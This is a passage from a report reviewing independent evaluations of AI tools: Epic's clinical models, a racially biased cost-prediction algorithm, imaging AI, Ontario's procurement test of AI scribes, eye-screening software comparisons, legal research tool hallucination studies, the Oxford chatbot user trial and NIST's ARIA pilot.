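| Sepsis Model, version 1 | 0.76 to 0.83 | 0.65 |
| Unplanned Readmission Model | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| End-of-Life Care Index | 0.89 | 0.76 |
| Risk of Patient No-Show | 0.77 | 0.62 |

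In seven studies covering more than 500,000 patients, the Deterioration Index, which predicts transfer to intensive care or death, matched the performance Epic had reported. Outside validation therefore does not always find a failure, although the tool's performance ranged from 0.63 to 0.85 across patient groups.

Some of the other gaps are less serious than they look. Two of the three studies of the End-of-Life Care Index covered only cancer patients, who are harder to rank by risk because most of them are seriously ill. The third covered 215,731 people aged 65 or older and found an AUC of 0.82. The pooled sepsis figure combines three studies, two of which used data from the same Michigan hospital over overlapping dates, so it probably counts some hospitalisations twice.

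### The revised sepsis model

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022 and trained it on Sepsis-3, a clinical definition that requires a suspected infection and signs of organ dysfunction. Hospitals can also retrain the model on their own records, and Epic recommends using at least 35,000 encounters. These changes address the main published criticisms, which suggests the criticism had an effect, though Epic may have had other reasons too.

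The new version performs much better. In a 2026 study of 227,091 encounters at four health systems, Wong and colleagues found AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92 for the new version and 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one, which they ran silently at the same hospitals. The new version's results were in line with the 0.83 to 0.86 that Epic had measured itself. Positive predictive value roughly doubled, from 7–14% to 13–26%. When the researchers counted only scores from before doctors appeared to recognise sepsis, the new version's AUC was still 0.80 to 0.90. A separate 2025 study of 35,076 emergency department encounters, which Tuttle and colleagues summarise, found an AUC of 0.90.

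These AUCs are somewhat inflated because many of the people included were never likely to have sepsis. Dutta and colleagues ran a locally trained copy of the model silently at Mass General Brigham, a health system in Massachusetts, and found an AUC of 0.89 under the Sepsis-3 definition. But 68% of the encounters were emergency visits that ended without admission. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, the AUC was 0.75.

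The same effect may explain part of the variation between the four health systems. The two with the highest AUCs had a median stay of about five hours, compared with 22 and 30 hours at the others. The 2021 result of 0.63 is also a poor baseline for the new version because it came from admitted patients. The comparison of both versions at the same hospitals is better evidence that Epic improved its model.

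Alert burden remains a problem. Wong and colleagues calculate that staff would need to assess 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who develops sepsis within the next 12 hours. They recommend silencing further alerts for a while after each one and simulated an eight-hour pause. Tuttle and colleagues tried the same pause on a copy of the model without local training, and the AUC across individual predictions fell from 0.62 to 0.53. Patients who later develop sepsis often trigger an early false alarm, and the pause can then suppress a later, correct alert. A hospital should therefore test its silencing rule along with the model.

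In August 2025, more than 100 organisations still used the first version, while 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used the second. By then, the Michigan study had been public for four years and the replacement had been available for about three.

### An algorithm that predicted cost

The other founding case, which is older, involved a fault in the training target. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) audited a commercial algorithm that a large academic hospital used to choose patients for a care-management programme. The programme offers extra help to people with complex needs. Patients who scored above the 97th percentile qualified automatically.

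The researchers compared the scores of 6,079 Black patients and 43,539 white patients with the health problems in their records. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had about 26% more chronic conditions than white patients with the same score. The algorithm did not use race as an input, and it predicted costs about equally well for both groups. But Black patients' care cost about $1,800 a year less than that of white patients with the same number of conditions, so Black patients received lower scores. The researchers estimated that removing the disparity would raise the proportion of automatically selected patients who were Black from 17.7% to 46.5%.

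The manufacturer responded more constructively than Epic did. It repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients in its own national data and found the same bias. It then worked with the researchers on a version that predicted a combination of health and cost, which reduced the excess of chronic conditions among Black patients by 84%. That figure comes from an experiment on existing data, not from use in hospitals.

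This is one of the clearest examples of an audit finding a failure in healthcare AI, but it required unusual access. The researchers had the algorithm's inputs, its scores and the outcome it was trained to predict, and they could link all three to patients' health. An assurance lab that received only the vendor's accuracy figures could not have repeated the audit.

### Imaging AI in several hospitals

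Imaging models often lose accuracy on outside data too. Soliman cites a 2022 review in which 70 of 86 deep learning algorithms did worse on external images, about a quarter of them substantially.

Soliman designed the simulations of poorer CT scans as a check that hospitals could run on a lung-nodule detector after deployment. A hospital needs scans with known settings but no proprietary data from the scanner's manufacturer, and it can run the check alongside routine equipment tests. In Soliman's trial, the detector found 42% fewer nodules with slices 5 mm thick, because thick slices average a small nodule with the tissue around it, which reduces its contrast. In one scan, the detector found none of the ten nodules under any condition, and in another it marked the wrong places with high confidence.

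This trial provides little evidence of how the detector would perform at a new hospital. Its scans came from LIDC-IDRI, the public collection from which the detector's training set was drawn, so the detector may have seen some of them before. It still found fewer than half of the nodules, which suggests that something was wrong with the set-up. The comparison between slice thicknesses is more useful than the starting detection rate.

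PACS-AI is an open-source platform that runs imaging models inside a hospital's own systems. Six Canadian institutions have installed it, but *Lessons learned from deploying imaging AI with the open PACS-AI platform* (Kadoury, Hussin and colleagues, 2026) reports usage data from only one, the Montreal Heart Institute. Over about six weeks, three models that read X-ray videos of the heart's arteries completed 515 of the 607 jobs they received. The other 92 all failed because the imaging study contained no images of the type the model needed.

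One of the three models, DeepRV, estimates how well the right side of the heart is pumping. Its AUC was 0.80 on data from the hospital that developed it and 0.75 on 2,247 studies from San Francisco, a modest drop whose cause Kadoury and colleagues do not identify. The AUC varied much more between groups of patients. It was 0.65 in people with a severe type of heart attack and 0.55, close to chance, when the blockage was in the right coronary artery. That artery usually supplies the right side of the heart, so the model is weakest in patients for whom its estimate matters a great deal. A later test during 82 procedures for the severe type of heart attack gave an AUC of 0.83, but that is too few patients to establish how well the model works for them.

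The same model also gave different results with different versions of PyTorch, a standard programming library, because some versions process images differently. The team now sends ten benchmark examinations with each model so that a hospital can confirm it gets the expected answers before using it. The team also found missing model files and one information sheet that listed the wrong type of scan. It found these defects before any clinician saw results from the affected models, unlike the defects in the Epic and care-management cases.

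Clinicians at the Montreal institute rated 638 reports, and 78% of the ratings were positive. In the 140 negative ratings, clinicians cited a missed finding 41 times and the wrong images or the wrong side of the body 19 times. The ratings don't measure accuracy, because they covered only 15% of reports and clinicians were more likely to review cases that the system had flagged. The platform's developers also wrote up these results.

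### What hospital records cannot show

Records contain only what somebody noticed and wrote down. Under Sepsis-3, a patient counts as having sepsis only if a doctor ordered both a culture and antibiotics. If everyone overlooks a patient's sepsis, a correct alert counts as a false alarm. Alerts could help these patients most, so validation on records may underrate a model that finds them. The care-management audit may likewise have understated how ill the Black patients were, because it counted recorded conditions, and people with poor access to doctors get fewer diagnoses.

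The timing of a label can also affect how accurate a model appears. One of the Montreal models, which estimates the heart's pumping strength, appeared less accurate when the ultrasound scan used to check it took place more than two days later. The heart can change in that time, so the model may have been right in some of the cases counted as errors.

Once a model is in use, its alerts can change the records that researchers use to judge it. An alert may prompt a doctor to order a culture and antibiotics, which can help turn an uncertain case into a recorded case of sepsis and make the alert look correct. Wong and colleagues recognised this risk in their 2026 study. A large distortion is unlikely there, because they found no significant change in sepsis rates after the new version went live, and all four health systems had already been using alerts from the old one. Silent tests, like the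 one at Mass General Brigham, avoid the problem.

Publication bias may make Epic's tools look better or worse than they are. Patel and colleagues warn that studies with unfavourable results may be less likely to be published. But a failure in a model used by hundreds of hospitals makes a more striking paper than a routine confirmation. Nobody knows which effect is stronger, so the share of published validations that find a problem is not a reliable estimate of the share of deployed models that have one.

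These models are all narrow, so their results apply only partly to general-purpose AI. Researchers can check a sepsis score against one recorded outcome, but they cannot check a scribe's note or a chatbot's answer that way, so the size of the drops in AUC does not carry over. The problem of models relying on clinicians' existing suspicions could carry over, because a chatbot tested on case summaries written after diagnosis benefits from everything the doctor thought to ask, examine and write down.

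These studies also don't measure harm. Epic's first model missed 1,709 sepsis cases at Michigan, but doctors often recognised sepsis without its help, so fewer patients than that were neglected. Of the 843 patients it flagged, 660 got antibiotics in time. To learn whether a model helps or harms patients, researchers have to compare care with and without it. Results for Epic's sepsis alerts conflict. A randomised study at MetroHealth in Cleveland, discussed in Healthcare IT News' *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research*, found that patients got antibiotics sooner with the alerts. Another study, which Kamran and colleagues cite, found no improvement in the time to antibiotics.

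## Independent comparisons of competing products

A validation study of one product does little to help a hospital choose between five. If one AI scribe made errors in 10% of notes and another made errors in 15% in a different study, the gap could come from the patients, the microphones or the strictness of the reviewers. A head-to-head comparison addresses this by giving every product the same cases and marking the results the same way. Public bodies and universities have run such comparisons on AI scribes, eye-screening software and legal research tools. The most revealing is a test by the Canadian province of Ontario, because it was part of a real purchase.

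### Ontario's test of AI scribes

Since April 2025, Supply Ontario, the province's procurement agency, has kept a list of approved AI scribes that doctors, nurse practitioners and therapists can buy. A year later, the Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) revealed details of how vendors got onto the list.

Vendors first had to attest that their products met requirements including security controls and the ability to generate comprehensive notes. Supply Ontario then scored the bids, basing a small part of each score on a test. It sent every vendor the same two recordings of simulated conversations between a health professional and a patient. The vendors ran their own products on the recordings and sent back the notes. Medical professionals from OntarioMD, which helps doctors adopt digital tools, and Ontario Health, a provincial health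 agency, judged whether the notes were accurate and complete.

They found errors in the notes of all 20 vendors that went on to win approval:

- Nine products fabricated content.
- Twelve recorded a different drug from the one the doctor had prescribed.
- Seventeen missed key details about the patient's mental health in at least one conversation, and six of those did so in both.

Some fabrications added steps to the treatment plan that nobody had mentioned, such as blood tests or a referral for therapy. Evaluators also found notes stating "no masses found" when the conversation had not mentioned masses. An invented negative finding is particularly dangerous because the next doctor may assume an examination was done and not repeat it.

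These errors cost no approved vendor its place, because accuracy hardly counted.

| Criterion | Maximum points | Share of total | Average among approved vendors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presence in Ontario | 159 | 30% | 136 |
| Accuracy of notes | 20 | 4% | 12 |
| Bias controls | 10 | 2% | 6 |
| All criteria, including others | 530 | 100% | 405 |

The pass mark was 371, and no criterion had a minimum score. A vendor with zero for accuracy and average marks on the other criteria would have passed with 393 points. Having a local headquarters and local partners was worth about eight times as many points as producing accurate notes.

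The vendors had attested that their notes were comprehensive, but outside clinicians showed before approval that they often were not. This comes close to catching errors the vendors had missed, but the Auditor General does not describe the vendors' own test results, so some vendors may have already known about the errors.

Later accounts disagree about who ran the test and when. The C.D. Howe Institute (2026), a Canadian think tank, attributes it to staff from Ontario Health and the Ministry of Health, and applies the findings to tools in use through summer 2025. Canadian Healthcare Technology (2026) places it before Ontario recommended the scribes to doctors in 2024. According to the audit, Supply Ontario conducted the test, clinicians from OntarioMD and Ontario Health marked it, and the Ministry of Health was consulted on the procurement. The audit gives no date for the test, but because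 the test was part of the bidding, the notes probably date from before the arrangement began in April 2025.

### The government's reply

Stephen Crawford, the minister responsible for procurement, told reporters that the fabrications came from a review of the scribes and were "not actually in operational use with doctors", according to Canadian HR Reporter's *AI systems for Ontario doctors hallucinate*. He is correct about the test, but that is not very reassuring, because Supply Ontario approved the same products for use with patients and the audit describes no step requiring vendors to fix the errors first.

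The Auditor General reports no case of a scribe's note harming a patient. This is weak evidence of safety, because the auditors examined procurement documents, not patients' records. Doctors may have corrected most errors before signing. OntarioMD had told them to review every note, but the scribes did not have to include a feature that made doctors confirm they had done so.

Supply Ontario accepted most of the recommendations. It will require vendors to submit bias test results, and it will consider live demonstrations and look into making doctors confirm that they have reviewed each note. It refused to give accuracy, bias and security more weight, saying that the mandatory and technical criteria together already weighted them appropriately. That seems inconsistent with a formula under which a product could score zero for accuracy and still pass.

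Supply Ontario did agree to introduce minimum scores, which could matter more than the weighting because a vendor that fails a minimum is excluded, however few points the criterion carries. But in its reply, Supply Ontario described these minimums as a way to emphasise security and privacy, and did not mention accuracy. Without a minimum for accuracy, the next test could end the same way.

### What two conversations can show

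The test is good evidence that scribes as a class made serious errors. Of the 40 notes the 20 products produced, 23 missed key mental-health details (11 products missed them once and six missed them twice). A rare fault could not plausibly appear this often unless the two recordings were far harder than a normal visit.

The test is poor evidence about which scribe to buy. If all 20 products were equally likely to miss such details, at the test's overall rate of 57.5% of notes, chance alone would produce about 6.6 products that failed twice and 16.4 that failed at least once. The actual figures were six and 17, so the three products that missed nothing could easily have been lucky.

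The drug errors are harder to interpret because every product was tested on the same recordings. If all 12 products got the same unusual drug name wrong, that would show that the name is difficult, not that all 12 scribes are unreliable. A test with 20 different prescriptions would distinguish between these explanations. The published counts also don't include severity, so a wrong dose form and a dangerous substitution could look the same.

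Finding no errors would have been very weak evidence of reliability. A scribe that avoids an error in two independent notes could still make it in up to 78% of consultations, by the calculation behind the rule of three. The Veterans Health Administration's comparison of scribes used five visits, a larger but still small sample. Ontario asked vendors to describe how they controlled for bias but did not test how well their products handled accents.

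More recordings would have added little work compared with the rest of the procurement. Twenty vendors and 50 conversations would produce 1,000 notes, and a clinician spending ten minutes on each would need about 167 hours. Although that is a lot of work for one person, it is modest for a province buying for its whole health sector.

### Eye-screening software and the choice of threshold

Larger samples are easier to assemble where hospitals already hold thousands of graded cases. Diabetes can damage the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, and cause blindness. Screening programmes photograph patients' eyes, and trained graders look for signs of this disease, called diabetic retinopathy. Several companies sell software that does the first reading of the photographs.

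*Multicenter, Head-to-Head, Real-World Validation Study* (Lee, Yanagihara and colleagues, 2021) tested seven algorithms on 311,604 images from 23,724 American veterans in Seattle and Atlanta. Every algorithm either had regulatory approval or was in clinical use somewhere. Their sensitivity ranged from 51% to 86% and specificity from 60% to 84%, measured against the original human grades.

Specialists then regraded 735 of the screening visits without seeing the original grades. Only one algorithm did about as well as the veterans' original graders on both sensitivity and specificity. Another missed 26% of cases of proliferative retinopathy, the most advanced form, while the human graders missed none. Although the study was large, the 26% figure is based on few patients. The published percentages and significance test imply that the algorithm missed 11 of 43 cases, so its true miss rate could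 plausibly be between about 15% and 40%.

The English comparison four years later was more favourable. Rudnicka, Shakespeare and colleagues, in *Automated retinal image analysis systems to triage for grading of diabetic retinopathy* (2025), tested eight products on about 1.2 million images from the National Health Service's screening programme in north-east London. They wanted to know whether software could sort the images so that human graders need only look at the ones it flagged.

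| Product | Cases needing referral that it flagged | Proliferative cases flagged | Visits with no retinopathy flagged | Visits left for human graders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MONA | 84.2% | 96.8% | 4.3% | 22.8% |
| Remidio | 87.0% | 97.1% | 8.6% | 28.3% |
| Retmarker | 83.7% | 97.7% | 18.2% | 32.7% |
| OphtAI | 89.8% | 95.8% | 13.2% | 34.1% |
| EyeArt | 98.2% | 99.4% | 26.4% | 48.5% |
| DRISTi | 87.2% | 98.7% | 38.9% | 49.8% |
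| Eyecheckup | 95.8% | 97.5% | 50.6% | 64.9% |
| NEC | 98.7% | 99.5% | 61.4% | 73.5% |

Buyers can use these figures to choose between products. EyeArt beats DRISTi on every measure in the table, which nobody could have established from two separate studies. MONA would remove more than three-quarters of the graders' work but miss about 3,900 of the 24,479 cases that needed referral, while NEC would miss about 320 but remove only a quarter of the work. Most of the missed cases involved mild retinopathy with signs of damage near the centre of the retina, not advanced disease.

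Rudnicka and colleagues conclude that all eight products matched or beat the first human grader on moderate and advanced disease. For proliferative cases, this conclusion depends on what counts as a success for the human. First graders marked 95.8% of these cases for referral, and no product did worse. But a flag from the software meant only that it had found some sign of retinopathy. Human graders noticed some sign in 98.4% of the cases, which is enough to send the images to a second grader, and only three products beat that figure. The comparison favours the humans in one respect, because the first grader's own verdict sometimes became the reference answer.

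The products' performance on serious disease varied little by ethnicity, sex or deprivation. False alarm rates varied much more, especially by age. Among visits that needed no referral, DRISTi flagged 25% for patients aged 30 to 44 and 66% for those aged 75 or over. A clinic with many elderly patients would therefore save less work than expected from the overall figures.

Much of the difference between the two studies' results comes from the threshold for referral, though the software may also have improved between 2021 and 2025. The veterans' programme refers patients with any retinopathy, even if mild, while the English programme refers only more serious cases. If the London researchers had counted mild cases too, the products' sensitivity would have ranged from about 59% to 97%, a spread at least as wide as the one among the veterans.

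The sites also took photographs differently. Staff in London and Atlanta used eye drops to widen patients' pupils, while staff in Seattle did not routinely use them. Human graders could not read the photographs from 16% of visits in Seattle, compared with 2.5% in Atlanta, where technicians also retook poor pictures. The algorithms did better overall in Atlanta. A hospital should therefore look for a comparison that matches its own referral rule and photography routine, even if a larger or newer study exists.

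A Finnish study compared more algorithms than the London study, but on fewer patients. In *Comparison of 21 artificial intelligence algorithms in automated diabetic retinopathy screening*, Kubin, Huhtinen and colleagues (2024) tested the algorithms on images of 156 patients from a handheld camera. Average sensitivity was 77.5% and average specificity 80.6%, with large differences between algorithms. Even if half of the patients had needed referral, a sensitivity of 77.5% would have had a margin of error of about nine percentage points either way. The study is useful to a clinic that owns this type of camera, but its ranking of the algorithms is much less reliable than the London study's.

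### Legal research tools and their advertised accuracy

Researchers compared legal research tools to check their vendors' claims. These tools answer lawyers' questions in prose and cite supporting cases. They use retrieval-augmented generation, in which the software searches a database for relevant documents and passes them to a language model along with the question. LexisNexis advertised "hallucination-free" linked citations, and an executive at Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, said the technique reduced hallucinations "to nearly zero". Neither company had published evidence for its claim.

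In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) tested three of these tools on 202 questions in spring 2024. They registered the questions publicly beforehand so that they could not select the ones the tools got wrong. They counted an answer as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support it. LexisNexis's Lexis+ AI hallucinated on 17% of questions and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research on 33%. Thomson Reuters's other tool, Ask Practical Law AI, hallucinated on slightly more than one in six and gave incomplete answers to 62%.

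The 16-point gap between the two main products, Lexis+ AI and Westlaw, is unlikely to be due to chance, because the margin of error is about five percentage points for Lexis+ AI and six or seven for Westlaw. A second marker who knew only the written criteria agreed with the first on 85% of 48 sampled answers.

Many of the errors would be difficult for a busy lawyer to spot. Westlaw's tool generated a false claim that Nebraska's highest court had reversed a US Supreme Court decision, which a state court cannot do. Lexis+ AI described one precedent as good law and cited as support the decision that had overturned it. When the researchers asked about notable opinions by a fictional judge, the tool named a real case that another judge had decided. LexisNexis's advertisement was accurate only in that the links led to real documents.

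These were failures of the application, not just the model inside it. Westlaw's tool appears to run on OpenAI's GPT-4, which the researchers also tested without a legal database. GPT-4 hallucinated more often than any of the three legal tools, so a general evaluation of GPT-4 would have made the products look worse than they were. Such an evaluation also could not have shown whether a product would retrieve an overturned case and treat it as current law.

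Thomson Reuters first objected to the choice of product. The first version of the study covered Ask Practical Law AI, which searches a collection of practice guides, but not the Westlaw tool, which searches cases and statutes. LawSites' *Stanford Will Augment Its Study Finding That AI Legal Research Tools Hallucinate* (2024) called the result "by no means a fair comparison". That criticism was right, but Thomson Reuters had refused several requests from the researchers for access to the Westlaw tool, according to a Stanford statement in Artificial Lawyer's *Stanford GenAI Study Debacle* (2024). The company then granted access, and the Westlaw tool hallucinated at about twice the rate of LexisNexis's, according to the headline of LawSites' *In Redo of Its Study, Stanford Finds Westlaw's AI Hallucinates* (2024).

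Mike Dahn, head of Westlaw product management, also objected in a reply published by Thomson Reuters that the study included types of question the company's customers rarely or never ask. The company measured about 90% accuracy in its own tests, which used hundreds of real research questions. Two lawyers graded each answer, and a senior lawyer settled disagreements.

This criticism has some merit. Twenty-two of the Stanford questions rested on a false premise, and another 30 asked for simple facts such as who wrote an opinion. But the tools were most accurate on the false-premise questions and did worse on the kinds that resemble ordinary legal work, so removing the odd questions would not have closed the gap. Different definitions could explain part of it. The researchers counted about 42% of the Westlaw tool's answers as accurate, but another 25% were incomplete, so 67% contained no hallucination.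 That is still far below 90%, and outsiders cannot explain the difference without seeing the company's questions and grades.

Dahn proposed a consortium with Stanford and others to develop benchmarks for legal AI. Vendors know what customers ask, so their involvement could make the questions more realistic, but it could also let them influence which questions are left out. A consortium could reduce that risk by drawing questions at random from real use and having people outside the companies grade the answers.

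The percentages are out of date because the researchers tested Lexis+ AI in March and April 2024 and the Westlaw tool in late May, and the technology behind both has changed greatly since. A law firm choosing a tool today can reuse the method and the definition of a hallucination, but it should not rely on the ranking.

### Who takes part and who runs the software

Researchers can only rank the products they obtain. Lee and colleagues invited 23 companies, and five took part. Rudnicka and colleagues allowed 15 months for software submissions, and eight of the 25 companies they invited took part. They acknowledge that some vendors may have stayed away because they feared poor results, and that those who took part may have trained their products on patients similar to those in the study. Both effects would make the products in the study look better than the market as a whole.

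To encourage participation, Lee and colleagues agreed to hide which algorithm belonged to which company. UW Medicine's *AI algorithms detect diabetic eye disease inconsistently* names the five companies, but a clinic still cannot find out whose algorithm missed a quarter of the proliferative cases, which is a lot to withhold in order to recruit five participants. The London researchers published every result by name, and 32% of the companies they invited took part, compared with 22% in Lee's study. Eyenuk, Retmarker and the supplier of OphtAI took part in both, so naming products does not necessarily deter vendors.

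Ontario had much less trouble getting vendors to take part, because they wanted to be on its list. A large buyer can make testing a condition of the sale, which academics cannot do. Ontario then gave up much of this advantage by letting vendors run the test themselves. The vendors signed a statement that the notes were unedited, but the Auditor General points out that they could have processed the recordings several times or altered the notes. If any vendor did so, its product's real error rate is probably higher than the rate measured in the test.

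The eye-screening researchers controlled their tests more tightly than the legal researchers did. For the veterans' study, each company sent a computer loaded with a fixed version of its software. The software ran without an internet connection, and the researchers erased the computer afterwards. In London, the vendors' software processed the images on the researchers' secure server, and the vendors never saw the human grades. The legal researchers typed questions into the same web pages that customers use. This tests the real product, but a vendor can block the test by refusing an account.

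Control over the software matters less if the buyer accepts the vendor's word on everything else. In Ontario, 11 of the 20 approved vendors supplied no outside security audit or certification. Healthy Debate's *If AI scribes were the test run, Supply Ontario has lessons* criticises Supply Ontario for also relying on vendors' own statements about privacy and data storage.

Testing a fixed version of each product makes the comparison fair, but the results start to go out of date immediately. The C.D. Howe Institute notes that scribes are changing quickly and recommends regular evaluation. Repeating the tests would take fairly little work for eye screening, since a programme that has already graded its images can run each new version on them, provided vendors never train on the answers. Repeating the legal study would take much more work, because lawyers have to read every new answer and check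 its citations. Scribes fall in between, because the recordings can be reused but somebody must mark the new notes. Vendors that have seen the recordings can also tune their products to them.

### Whether the results affect a purchase

Nobody was required to act on the academic comparisons. Lee and colleagues warned that some of the algorithms would pose a serious hazard to patients, but they had no authority over the clinics and regulators that had already accepted those algorithms. The London study is more likely to influence buyers because it used standards set in advance. The English programme expects human graders to exceed 85% sensitivity and 80% specificity, and only Remidio met both. However, more false alarms are acceptable in software that only sorts images for human review, so the NHS would have to decide which standard to apply before using the results to exclude a product.

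Of these tests, only Ontario's was tied to a purchasing decision, and it had by far the fewest cases. Ontario's list is also optional, so doctors can buy a scribe that was never tested for it. The Auditor General contrasts this with England, where health organisations should, under guidance from April 2025, use only scribes that have been assessed for safety and registered as medical devices. Requiring registration is stricter than offering an optional list, but hospitals can't tell from registration which scribe makes the fewest errors.

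The Ontario audit gives the number of products that made each kind of error but doesn't name them. Supply Ontario's *Tender-20123* now lists at least 26 qualified vendors, and a doctor choosing among them cannot tell from the audit which products recorded the wrong drug.

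## Controlled experiments with expert-written scenarios and with users

In the product comparisons, testers chose the recording, photograph or typed question that went into each product. But a user with a bad headache must decide what to tell a chatbot and how to interpret its reply. Some experiments include both steps by giving members of the public a written scenario and a chatbot. Others have experts write the messages instead, which costs less and gives every chatbot the same test. The two designs can produce very different results for the same model.

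### The Oxford trial

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial at the University of Oxford with 1,298 British adults. Three doctors agreed on ten scenarios, from a common cold to a bleed around the brain, and on the right level of care for each. The five levels ran from self-care to an ambulance. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, listed the conditions that could explain each scenario.

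Participants imagined being the patient, chose a level of care and named the conditions they had considered. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group that could use anything they would normally use at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to a trusted website, usually the National Health Service site. Each group produced 600 answers. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models.

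| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone named a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model named one while talking to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant named one in the final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |
| Model alone chose the right level of care | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| Participant chose the right level of care | under 44.2% | under 44.2% | under 44.2% |

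The control group, which used a search engine, did better at naming conditions. Its odds of naming a relevant one were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users, which implies that it did so in no more than about 48% of answers. The two groups did not differ significantly in choosing the level of care.

On average, accuracy fell by about 26 percentage points between the full scenario and the conversation, and by at least 34 more between the conversation and the participant's answer. Participants' failure to pick out a correct suggestion therefore lowered accuracy more than the earlier problems did. Choosing was hard because the models mentioned 2.2 conditions per conversation, and only 34% of those were relevant. Of the conditions that participants listed, 39% were relevant, only slightly better than if they had picked from the chatbot's suggestions at random.

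The 95% figure for the models alone probably exaggerates the gap. An answer counted as correct if it included any relevant condition, and participants listed only 1.3 conditions on average, so a model that listed more had more chances to be right. Choosing a level of care doesn't have this problem, because everyone picked one of five options. On that task, the models alone averaged 56% and participants about 43%. This gap is much smaller, and for Llama 3 it could be due to chance. The models alone also chose the wrong level of care nearly half the time, which a developer could have found without recruiting participants.

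The researchers read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16 of them, the user's opening message gave only part of the necessary information, and in seven of those the user added symptoms later. One person given the gallstones scenario did not say where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came. The models also made mistakes, and in one conversation a model recommended both an incomplete American phone number and Australia's emergency number.

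Two participants with the brain bleed scenario told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. GPT-4o correctly told one to seek emergency care but told the other to lie down in a dark room. Only the first had mentioned that the headache came on suddenly, which is an important warning sign, so the replies had a medical reason to differ, although Bean and colleagues present them as inconsistent. Still, a doctor would have asked about the onset, and GPT-4o advised rest without that information.

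*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) argues that most medical tests of LLMs skip this stage, in which a patient's vague complaint becomes a usable description. It cites a classic study of 80 new outpatients. In 66 of them, the diagnosis doctors made from the referral letter and the patient's history matched the one they finally accepted. A test case that already includes a good history therefore gives the model much of the information it needs to make a diagnosis.

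### Exam questions and simulated patients as substitutes

Bean and colleagues checked whether exam questions would have predicted their results, using 236 questions about the same conditions from MedQA, a benchmark built from medical licensing exams. The models usually passed, and in several cases a model scored above 80% on questions about a condition while its users scored below 20% on the matching scenario. An exam question supplies the important facts and a short list of possible answers, so it doesn't test either of the steps where the trial's participants had trouble.

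Exam scores also had little relation to which scenarios participants found hard. That result is less certain because some conditions had very few questions (six for tinnitus and ten for the brain bleed), and small samples can hide a correlation. But small samples don't explain why the exam scores were so much higher overall.

The researchers then replaced the participants with GPT-4o. They told it to play a patient with no medical knowledge, gave it a scenario and had it consult each of the three models, for 300 conversations in all. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 61% of the time and chose the right level of care 57% of the time. The models alone had named a relevant condition in 95% of cases, so a developer running this simulation would have seen that performance dropped in conversation, but would have greatly underestimated the drop.

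The simulation was worse at showing where the problem lay. When choosing a level of care, the simulated patients got all ten attempts right or all ten wrong in 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, while real people varied far more. When naming conditions, their scores for each scenario were unrelated to real people's scores. As a simulated patient, GPT-4o probably passes on the details of a written case more completely and consistently than people do, whatever its instructions say about medical knowledge.

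### How far the Oxford result applies now

The trial ran from August to October 2024, and developers have since replaced all three models. Newer ones may ask better questions or state their advice more clearly. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on medical benchmarks but think it unclear whether users would benefit. In August 2026, *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* still cited the 2024 data as evidence of the gap between models and their users. Until somebody repeats the trial with current models, its percentages are weak evidence of how today's chatbots perform, but it remains stronger evidence that exam scores can miss a failure of this size.

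The participants were also not ill. Real patients know their own symptoms without having to read them and have more reason to be careful, but they may be frightened or in pain, so they could do better or worse than the participants did.

Chatbots do not always do badly in trials with users. *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*, by Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues, describes a trial on political information run by researchers including staff of the UK's AI Security Institute. The chatbots did as well as web search. The Oxford participants also matched their control group on level of care, so on that measure the two trials agree. Matching a search engine is disappointing in medicine only because tests without users suggested the chatbots would do much better.

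### Fixed prompts, attackers and ordinary users in ARIA 0.1

NIST, the American standards agency, has compared testing methods on finished applications. *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025) reports that five organisations submitted seven applications to the pilot, ARIA 0.1. The three tasks were discussing a television series without giving away the plot, planning meals within dietary limits, and planning travel. NIST chose these harmless tasks to stand in for serious risks. A plot spoiler, for example, represents private or dangerous information that an application should withhold.

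The pilot used three methods. In model testing, each application received a fixed list of prompts. In red teaming, people tried to make it break its rules. In field testing, people used it as they might in ordinary life. Annotators judged the resulting dialogues, and the human testers filled in questionnaires. NIST combined the judgments and questionnaire answers into risk scores from 0 to 10, where higher is worse. NIST (2025) gives example scores for three of the applications.

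| | Travel planner | TV guide | Meal planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed prompts | 0.72 | 2.29 | 6.30 |
| Red teaming | 2.88 | 3.55 | 3.39 |
| Field testing | 2.36 | 4.29 | 2.80 |
| Overall | 2.88 | 4.29 | 6.30 |

Field use showed more risk than the fixed prompts for the travel planner and the TV guide, but much less for the meal planner. The overall score in each column is the highest of the three above it, and a different method produced that highest score each time. Fixed prompts alone would have missed most of the travel planner's measured risk, and a field test alone would have missed more than half of the meal planner's.

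The prompts may explain the meal planner's result. They included requests for a Fourth of July barbecue in vegetarian, nut-free and coeliac-safe versions, and one for food "the more raw, the better". Field testers planned meals around their own preferences and may seldom have made such difficult requests. If so, the fixed prompts measured how the application handles hard requests, while the field test measured how often ordinary people make them. Hospital kitchen staff would care about how it handles hard requests even if most of their patients could eat anything.

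NIST also calculated the scores differently across the three methods. With fixed prompts, only annotators judged the application. For the other two methods, NIST averaged the annotators' and testers' scores. In the travel planner's field test, annotators gave a risk score of 3.06 and testers gave 1.67, so the application looked safer partly because its users were more generous. Users may not notice some errors, such as a wrong bus route, until they travel.

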